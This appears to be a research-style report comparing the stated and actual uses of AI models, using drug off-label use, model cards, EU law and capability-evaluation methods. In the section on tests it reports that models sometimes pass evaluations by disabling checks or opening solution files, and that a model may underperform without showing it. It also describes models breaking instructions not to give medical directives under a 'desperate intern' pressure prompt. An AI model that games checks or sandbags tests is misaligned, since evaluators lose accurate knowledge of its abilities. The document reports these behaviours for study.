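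Suppliers also helped find uses. In 1893 a General Electric salesman won an order from a South Carolina textile mill with the most expensive bid. He proposed seventeen ceiling-mounted motors that did not give off sparks, because the air in the mill was full of lint. In 1905 a Detroit electricity company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. Even then, somebody had to study the customer's factory, and Devine notes that the gains did not come automatically.

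### Are language models a general-purpose technology?

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models such as OpenAI's GPT series have all three marks of a general-purpose technology, a term economists also shorten to GPT. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would let a worker do each of 19,265 tasks from American jobs in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They judged that it would for about 15% of the tasks with a language model alone, and for 47% to 56% when they included software that developers had built, or could be expected to build, on top of such models.

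The researchers took the range of jobs affected as evidence of wide use, and the gap between 15% and roughly half as evidence that the models would prompt further inventions. They relied on earlier research to show continuing improvement, which is now the easiest of the three criteria to accept because the models have progressed since then.

The evidence for the other two is weaker. *GPTs are GPTs* measures what language models could do for people at work, not how much people were using them, and the raters had to imagine much of the software. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The method also starts from tasks that people already do, so it can't count new ones. Someone who went through a list of factory jobs in 1890 and asked which ones an electric motor could speed up might well have missed the gains from rearranging the building.

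Anyone who called a recent invention a general-purpose technology in 1999 or 2023 was partly making a forecast, because wide use and further inventions only become visible once other industries have adopted a technology. The electric motor would have looked like a minor product in 1899. Language models have come into very wide use since 2023, which removes most of the doubt about whether they meet that criterion. But adoption figures alone cannot show whether firms have made inventions of their own. An employee pasting emails into a chatbot is rather like a factory attaching an electric motor to its old shafts, yet adoption figures count this in the same way as a firm reorganising its work around a model.

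Economists have also applied the label "general-purpose technology" freely. David and Wright complained in 1999 that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because lists of such technologies included waterwheels, railways, lasers, the internet, mass production and chemical engineering. They doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggested that some were parts of larger ones. One could similarly treat language models as part of machine learning or computing. Eloundou and colleagues argue that even this small part of machine learning meets the criteria on its own.

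Predicting what an AI service might do doesn't require settling this question, because a product such as a medicine can have many unplanned uses without transforming the economy.

### New uses for old medicines

Medicines are the best-measured case, because regulators approve each drug for stated uses and databases record later uses. Doctors call a use the regulator has not approved "off-label".

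In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a national survey of American doctors to estimate that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, or about 150 million cases. In 73% of those cases, there was little or no scientific support for the use, so about 15% of all use of these drugs was both unapproved and poorly supported. The rates varied a lot between drugs. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83% of use was off-label. Some of the poorly supported treatments may have worked, but nobody had properly shown that they did.

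Drug companies know their products well and spend heavily on research, but clinicians who use the drugs have still found many new uses for them. In the five years after American regulators approved 29 new drugs in 1998, the medical literature reported 143 new uses for them. Clinicians discovered 82 of these (57%) in their ordinary work, independently of research by drug companies or universities.

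In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio followed a larger group of drugs for longer. The 83 drugs, approved between 1998 and 2000, had gained 430 new uses by 2013. The researchers examined how each drug worked and which diseases were involved, and judged that 42% of the new uses were new functions rather than extensions of the original use to a similar illness. They call these new functions exaptations, after the term in biology for a feature that takes on a job it did not evolve to do. They did not count a use as an exaptation if it had already been published before the drug was on the market.

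The new functions were spread very unevenly across the drugs. There were 179, or about two per drug, but 46 of the 83 drugs had none and one had 45. The average would therefore have been little help to a company trying to predict how many a particular drug would have. New uses tended to appear fairly early. For the drugs approved in 1998, extending the count from 2003 to 2013 added only about 20%.

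### New uses and new properties

A new use for a product may come from discovering a new property of it or from finding another job for a known one. Almost all of the electric motor's uses came from known properties. Its makers knew from the start that it turned a shaft, and could state its speed and power. They didn't know how much a printer or a locomotive builder would gain from having a small motor on every machine.

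The developers of the drug Marsilid designed it to treat tuberculosis, but it also greatly improved patients' mood, and it became the first antidepressant. Few experts at the time thought a synthetic chemical could treat depression, so nobody could have worked out this use from what was known about the drug.

Thalidomide, the most extreme case that Andriani and colleagues studied, had both harmful and useful effects that were unknown when it went on sale as a sedative in the 1950s. It was withdrawn after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it as a sedative to a dying patient who had a painful complication of leprosy, and the complication cleared up. Researchers later found at least seven unanticipated biological mechanisms behind the drug's newer uses.

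Andriani and colleagues say that new uses of drugs very rarely reveal unknown properties. Most of the new functions relied on an effect that was already known. The researchers give a similar example from outside medicine. Radar led to radio astronomy, and physicists could in principle have predicted this because both depend on the same well-understood physics.

If a specification lists a product's properties accurately, people who understand their own work can often deduce new uses from it, and the maker can at least say what the product will do in each use. If a property is missing from the list, somebody has to observe it, usually by trying the product in conditions that its makers did not test.

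People find both new uses for the known properties of general models and new properties. A council that uses a language model to summarise objections to a planning application has found a new use for a well-known ability. Researchers found something closer to a new property when they added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, as did a Google team when it got a video generator to solve mazes.

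It is harder to tell a new use from a new ability in a language model than in a motor. When a customer pastes in a Kalamang word list and gets a translation, this could be a new use of the known ability to follow examples, or a previously unknown ability to translate Kalamang. Physics provides an agreed description of what a motor does, but language models have no such description, so the answer depends on how broadly somebody words the ability. A more practical test is whether the provider could have predicted the quality of the translation from results it already had. If it couldn't, it should treat the ability as new and test it.

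### Approving some uses and monitoring the rest

Drug regulators do not try to list everything a drug might do. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular uses after examining the evidence for them. Doctors may then prescribe it for other purposes, which is called off-label prescribing. Their reasons include avoiding an interaction with another drug and trying something else when the approved drugs have failed (Dartmouth, 2006). The manufacturer is not allowed to directly promote these uses.

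Regulators also monitor drugs after approval. They collect reports of suspected side effects, and can add warnings or withdraw a drug. In Britain they mark new drugs with a black triangle, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) describes as a warning to doctors to prescribe them cautiously.

This arrangement lets doctors discover new uses while restricting what companies can claim, but it is much less effective at producing evidence, as the 73% figure suggests. In *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong (2017) point out that doctors can apply a new use they discover to their own patients but often have very little incentive to spread it. As a result, a good discovery may stay in one clinic and a bad idea may go untested.

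An AI provider could do something similar by stating which uses it has tested, allowing others and watching for problems. Some laws already base duties on a system's intended use, and some companies publish data on what people ask their chatbots. But monitoring is easier for drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same while it is on sale, and a qualified doctor decides who should take it. Diseases also have a standard classification, and researchers would have struggled to count off-label uses without it. A translation service might have customers with no relevant training, and there is no standard list of the tasks they might give it. Even the fairly early discoveries about the drugs approved in 1998 were spread over five years, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period.

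## How do stated uses of AI models compare with what people do with them?

Developers usually state what an AI model is for in a model card, a short document that accompanies the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because organisations were using models in medicine, hiring and policing with very little information about where the models worked well. The people affected often had to discover the faults, as when a graduate student found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face.

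The proposed card is one or two pages long, and its section on intended use has three fields: main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the last field on warning labels on food and toys and on disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Another is a note referring people with colour photographs from a model that handles only black and white to a different one.

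These examples suit narrow models like the smile detector and the toxic-comment detector that Mitchell and colleagues documented. The developer of a smile detector can list most of the jobs that somebody might mistakenly give it, but nobody can complete such a list for a model that takes its task from the prompt.

### Excluding everything, or almost nothing

CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures with written descriptions, lets users make up their own categories, so it can sort pictures into cats and dogs or into weddings and funerals without further training. OpenAI dealt with this range of uses by excluding nearly all of them. It names AI researchers as the main intended users in the model card on the *clip vit large patch14* page of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and puts "any deployed use case" out of scope, whether commercial or not. It advises against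 even a restricted image search unless somebody has tested the model thoroughly for that purpose.

Other developers deployed CLIP despite OpenAI's exclusion. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released in 2022, uses the text-processing half of this same version of CLIP to interpret users' prompts. The exclusion was a fair warning about untested uses, but a very poor guide to how people would use the model.

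Companies that sell general models today instead offer them for almost any purpose and publish a usage policy that lists the forbidden ones. They also publish system cards, such as Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, which are much longer than the original model cards and concentrate on test results. Readers learn far more about the abilities the company thought to test than they would from a two-page card. But a chatbot's customers may assume that anything the policy doesn't forbid will work, whereas CLIP's users were supposed to test a use before relying on it.

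Some developers take a position between these. According to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), the card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, lists production use as out of scope unless someone has adequately assessed and reduced the risks.

### How often developers fill in the fields

Audits differ widely on how many model cards mention out-of-scope uses. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that, of 500 manually inspected cards, 99% lacked this information and 85% did not describe the model's direct use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. Both teams took their cards from Hugging Face, so most of the difference probably comes from which models they picked and how strictly they judged an entry. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for models in general.

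*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of what model cards contain, used software to examine all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half the models had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74% had a section on training and only 17% had one on limitations. Of the sections on uses, 58% described the task the model was built for, while 8% mentioned misuse or out-of-scope uses.

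Popular models have better documentation. In the same audit, 39% of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had a section on limitations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found some form of card for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but the quality was very uneven, and most of the models had standard licences that don't restrict use. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found at least one section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Less popular models lower the average considerably. In 2025, about two thirds of all models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

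Writing a model card takes little time. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers can benefit too. The hard part seems to be knowing what to write. Hugging Face found in research with its users that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to complete, as one would expect if developers don't know everything their models can do.

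Even a well-written statement of intended use may not reach the next company in the supply chain. Some organisations now keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the models and data in a product. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined such inventories for about 98,000 Hugging Face models and found the field for intended use empty in every one. Many of the models' cards do describe a use, so the descriptions are probably lost partly in the conversion from ordinary prose.

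### What people ask ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on actual use comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, when the service had 700 million weekly users. The main results in Chatterji, Cunningham and Deming (2025) come from a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted these conversations into categories to protect users' privacy.

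As Deming explained in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane utility*, the researchers classified single messages and let the model see up to ten earlier messages for context. A whole conversation may have no single purpose, because some people keep one conversation going and jump between subjects. The model needed context because a message such as "make it shorter" has no obvious purpose by itself. The researchers checked the classifications against human judgements of messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

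Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common use at work, while programming and self-expression had fairly small shares. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% in about a year. Eloundou and colleagues had based their estimate of what language models could do on tasks in American jobs, so it could not have covered most of what ChatGPT's users were soon doing, however accurate it was about those tasks.

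These categories are difficult to compare with any statement of intended use, because they group uses by subject rather than by whether a policy permits them. A question about chest pain might count as practical guidance or as seeking information. Whether it is also a forbidden request for a diagnosis depends on the wording, who is asking and what they do with the answer.

Company records show only the first two, and only in part. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study from November 2026, trainee family doctors in Germany told interviewers that they ask language models for possible diagnoses. Several make their own list first, then use the model to check whether they have missed anything. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. A log of the conversation would contain the request for diagnoses, but not the doctor's own list. The interviews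 have a weakness too, since people may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

Sampling also misses rare uses, some of which could matter a great deal. If one message in ten million asks for help with a particular kind of crime, a random sample of 1.1 million messages has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one such request. But if 700 million people each send ten messages a week, they make 700 such requests a week. A company can search all its records for a use it already worries about, but a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 70 million innocent messages a week.

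OpenAI's study covered consumers, so it leaves out businesses that build services on the company's models. It also can't cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Outsiders can't check the classifications against the private conversations. A more basic limit is that usage data records what people tried to do. It doesn't show how often the answers were right or what abilities the models have that nobody has yet thought to use.

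### Medical advice from models that disclaim it

Stated and actual use differ most clearly in medicine. Developers of general language models tell people not to rely on the models for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes. American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose, as something "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, explain that most language models escape regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because their makers disclaim medical use.

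For software that supports doctors' decisions, the FDA also looks at what the software does. It counts a program as a device if, for example, the program gives a specific instruction about diagnosis or treatment, or if the doctor cannot review the basis of its advice. It also counts programs that give advice in an emergency, because the doctor has no time for such a review.

Weissman and colleagues tested whether two general models could stay on the unregulated side of this line. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were assisting in a doctor's office, had no FDA authorisation and must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. Each model then received three requests in each of five branches of medicine. The first was about preventive care. The second described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a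 "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, meant to overcome the model's resistance. The researchers ran each request five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They then added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice from the FDA's guidance to the instructions and repeated the experiment.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
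| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, instructions only | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The table gives the share of final responses that the researchers judged to be like those of a medical device. The 48 examples made no difference to the overall rates in emergencies. GPT-4 had already broken the rule every time, even without the intern's plea. Llama-3 also began to give device-like advice about preventive care in four responses, but quickly replaced the text with an apology.

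Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice to be clinically appropriate, though some, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for trained staff. That judgment seems too favorable to Llama-3. Their list of sample recommendations includes aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin is not a standard treatment for either.

The experiment is small, the models are old, and the researchers tried only two sets of instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in December 2026. They also don't measure harm, since an answer telling a bystander to call an ambulance and give naloxone, the antidote to opioids, breaks the instructions but may save a life. The experiment is good evidence, though, that both models could do something very like a regulated job that their makers had disclaimed, and that neither a disclaimer nor a plain instruction removed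 the ability.

*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that language models which behave like therapists should meet the standards for medical devices, whatever their makers intend. The case is strong for a product that people use mainly as a therapist. But if regulators applied the same reasoning to everything a model can do, nearly every general model would count as a medical device, and would presumably also fall under the rules for legal advisers and flight instructors. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators might authorise a model for "generalized" decision support, or approve the company instead of each use, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad. Approving one use at a time, as the FDA does for drugs, at least gives the regulator a definite claim to check.

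### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act combines a test of purpose with a test of capability. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose largely determines whether the system is "high-risk", a category that includes tools for filtering job applications and marking exams. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it for its purpose and document it. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses that fall outside the stated purpose but can be expected.

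The Act treats general-purpose models differently. It defines them by their ability to do many different tasks well, however their developers sell them. A company that trained such a model and sold it only as a translator would still have the duties that apply to general-purpose models. This puts the distinction between the model and the service around it into law.

Article 25 of the Act covers people who change a system's purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a translation service, discovers that it can also rank job applicants, and starts using it for that. The agency has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, so it takes over the legal duties of a provider. The translation company must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the agency access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its service into a high-risk system.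 If it did specify this, the agency has to document an ability that the translation company may never have tested, and has no right under this article to the company's help.

Chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme because their providers advertise no particular purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by choosing a specific use, and may become the provider if that use is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the responsibility on the seller. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a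 use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it.

Both readings can be right, but for different sellers. A company that excludes recruitment everywhere, including in its advertising, can probably leave the responsibility to the agency that ignores the exclusion, but a company that advertises its tool for every office task probably can't. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

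Much of this is not yet in force because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates below come from the marked-up text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

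| Rules | What they depend on | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | What the model can do | 2 August 2025 |
| New ban on systems that make certain sexual images | Purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | Mainly intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | Mainly intended purpose | 2 August 2028 |

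In December 2026 the recruitment agency would therefore not yet have a provider's duties under the AI Act, although other laws, such as discrimination law, already apply to it.

The new ban is the most relevant of these rules to unplanned abilities. It covers sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. A company may not sell a system for making them. It also may not sell a system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. A provider can therefore break the law even if it never intended this use and its terms forbid it. Legislators could write this rule because they knew which ability they were worried about. A similar ban on undiscovered abilities would be much harder to draft.

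### Warnings, prohibitions and disclaimers

Developers use "out of scope" for at least three purposes, and a reader who wants to know what a model can do has to work out which applies.

A statement that a use is out of scope can be a warning about performance. When Mitchell and colleagues write that a model is not for texts under 100 tokens, they mean that it may do badly on short texts. Sometimes a developer has measured this, but often nobody has tested it. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* quotes a common statement that a model "was not trained to" give true accounts of people or events, and that this use is therefore beyond its abilities. That model may well be unable to do this, but the lack of training doesn't prove it. PaLM translated quite well, although its developers had not deliberately trained it to translate.

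A stated use can also be a prohibition. If a company forbids customers to write malicious software with its model, that doesn't mean the model can't write it. If anything, a specific prohibition is weak evidence that the model has the ability, because companies have little reason to forbid something their models obviously can't do. Many developers also rule out use in safety-critical systems because too much is at stake. A model might perform well there most of the time and still be unsuitable.

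Finally, the phrase can settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate "Scope" field in model cards for problems that the producer does not intend to fix or cannot fix. In one of its examples, prompt injections (hidden instructions that an attacker plants in the model's input) are out of scope for a language model without protections. The model still has the weakness, but the producer has announced that users must deal with it themselves. Similarly, the translation company's clause spares it from helping the recruitment agency.

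The statement "Not intended for medical advice" can mean three things at once: the developer has not tested the model on medical questions, customers must not ask it such questions, and the developer accepts no blame if they do. All three can be true of a model that would diagnose a patient correctly.

A statement of scope is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that someone tested for the ability and didn't find it. Developers could report these tests in the model card. If a developer wrote that the model had failed on 60 of 200 Finnish contracts, and included the prompts and the test date, a buyer would know how often the model failed and could check whether a different prompt or a newer version fixed the problem.

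## How well can tests show what a deployed service can do?

Tests are much better at showing what a service can do than what it can't. If a model translates 140 of 200 Finnish contracts correctly, the test has shown that it can translate Finnish contracts, but the 60 failures show only that those attempts failed. Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability implies that a different prompt might have turned some of them into successes.

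Even a successful result needs checking, because models sometimes pass a test by finding the answers online, disabling a check they would have failed, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to cut off internet access when a task doesn't need it and to search the records of each run for shortcuts. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body formed by nine countries and the European Union.

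### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a service succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees n failures and no successes can be 95% confident that p is below the value that would make this result only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
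|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A service that fails a task a hundred times in a row could still have a true success rate of just under 3%. At that rate, somebody who made another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

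The attempts also have to be independent, and repeating a prompt doesn't guarantee this. If a tester runs ten prompts ten times each, and success depends mainly on the wording, the hundred attempts give little more information than ten. The upper limit on the success rate is then closer to 26% than to 3%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget in the test. Statistics can account for sampling error, but not for the effect of prompts that nobody tried. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on one set of arithmetic problems beyond any reasonable confidence interval around the old score. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, observes that better prompting techniques keep raising scores, so it's hard to know whether a negative result is meaningful or whether the next technique will overturn it.

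### A protocol for elicitation

The usual remedy is to work harder at elicitation before drawing conclusions from a failure. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised its method in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and the International Network's guide adds practical details, including how to divide up the test. Together they describe a procedure like this:

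1. The testers decide what ability they want to measure and why. They choose a baseline, such as the model with a plain prompt, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot.
2. They divide the tasks into separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation.
3. They run the exploratory tasks and compare the results with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the company hosting the model has set it up badly or is running a compressed version.
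4. They fix failures that have little to do with the ability, such as refusals, broken tools and correct answers in the wrong format.
5. They try to improve the score on the tuning set with better prompts, tools, a different scaffold, several candidate answers, or copies of the model that criticise one another. They record every change, including those that didn't help.
6. They fix the set-up, run it several times on each evaluation task, and report the result with its uncertainty.
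7. They read the transcripts, especially of failures and odd results.

The fourth step can make a large difference to a negative result. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from AISI's own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use among the problems. A score that counts these as ordinary failures understates what the model could do for someone who got round them. But a tester who keeps repairing failures during the final evaluation is no longer testing the same set-up. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) let testers repair spurious failures at that stage, but not real ones.

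Testers separate the tuning tasks from the evaluation tasks because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 63%. On new tasks, its score would fall to around 50%.

This separation makes the estimated failure rate less precise. If a model fails on 60 of 200 contracts, its true failure rate on similar contracts probably lies between 24% and 37%. If testers use 150 of the contracts for exploration and tuning, and the model fails on 15 of the remaining 50, the range widens to between 19% and 44%. The International Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, since a tester with thousands of tasks doesn't need most of them for tuning.

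How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on who will use the result. A customer who buys translations wants to know how the service performs as sold, and a score from a set-up that took experts two weeks to build would mislead them. A government that worries about computer crime wants to know what a skilled attacker could achieve with the same model. AISI varies the effort to represent attackers with different skills and resources, which is more informative than a single "maximum" score. Testers who can fine-tune the model or see the probabilities behind its answers can also learn things that the answers alone don't show.

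A model may also perform worse on a test than it could without giving any sign of this in its output.

### How long the model may work

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a test. A large budget matters most when the model can use tools, notice its mistakes and try again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, June 2026) measured how much the budget affects scores. The study ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, covering 12 models and seven benchmarks in all.

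On the five main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens. When the text grew too long for the model's context window, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. The model could submit an answer, then revise it or try something different, up to 999 times. A second model ended runs that kept producing the same answer. In half the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

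The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The larger-budget column compares the largest budget with the highest budget that published tests typically use. The resubmission columns compare the first answer with the best one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
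|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

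The two gains of 0.3 have different explanations. Testers already give models a large token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, so doubling it added little. On HealthBench the typical budget is tiny, but every model's score had levelled off within it. At least with this scaffold, writing more didn't help a model that had no way to check its medical advice. The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of the budgets testers typically use.

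The resubmission figures overstate how well a service would do if it gave each customer one answer. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. As with pass@k, a service can get the gains from feedback only where something can check the answers.

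FrontierMath's gain is also uncertain, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The evidence from cybersecurity is stronger. All ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the models it tested solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the larger budget, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so many attackers could afford it.

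### Why low budgets understate newer models more

Tests with small budgets underestimate newer models more than older ones, because newer models can make better use of extra time. An older model tends to lose track of a long task or get stuck, so running it longer mostly costs more money, while a newer one may still be making progress when the test stops. A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, since they need more tokens, and these are often the tasks that separate a new model from its predecessor.

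The token budget greatly affects AISI's estimates. The institute measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a cybersecurity task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A regulator who relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

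McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks analyzed. Extra effort didn't always help newer models more than older ones. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting, probably because more of their first answers were right. They also gained less when the researchers split a fixed budget into ten attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models scored lower with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though only one of the ten had to succeed. A tester who kept using a protocol that suited older models could therefore understate what the newest models can do, even with the same total budget.

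Failure at one budget doesn't rule out success at a larger one. One practical approach is to stop raising the budget when scores have clearly levelled off. Another, which AISI attributes to the security company Irregular, is to calculate the cost per success, or the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a task succeeds 2% of the time on a budget of $2, 20% of the time on $10 and 25% of the time on $50. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success costs $100, $50 and $200 respectively, so the middle budget is the most economical. Cost per success is a sensible guide to what a business or a thief would find worthwhile, but it's less reassuring if somebody would pay $200 to complete the task once.

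### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolds can matter as much as budgets. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds, using five models and 139 questions from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between deciding on an action and carrying it out. In another, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools. In the most elaborate, the model has three roles, which are a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

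The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles on the harder questions, a gap of 28 points. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, which occurred with Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Neither method is entirely fair. Counting crashes as wrong answers penalizes a scaffold for something that has little to do with its merits, while excluding them could change the mix of questions, since the runs that crashed may not have been typical. Overall, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level had some runs missing.

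The scaffolds also came with different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points reflect both the scaffold and its tools. This matters to a developer who wants to know which one to change, but hardly to someone buying a finished service, which includes both. The two elaborate scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the scaffold. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model, which makes the comparison more even but less like ordinary use.

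More structure did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered only 22.6% of the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, 23 points below its best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the harder questions, at 86%, with the same scaffold. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but this was not true on the harder questions. A company can't assume that a scaffold that works well for one model will work well for the next, and a poor score may reflect a mismatch between the model and the scaffold.

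Three years earlier, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had tried to put improvements of this kind on a common scale. If a model trained with computation C improves after someone adds a tool or a better prompt, and a plain model would need computation C′ to match it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

A 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped the smaller model as much as increasing its training computation more than 20-fold. Asking models to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many tests. Most of the techniques studied were equivalent to a more than fivefold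 increase, and fine-tuning models to use them typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

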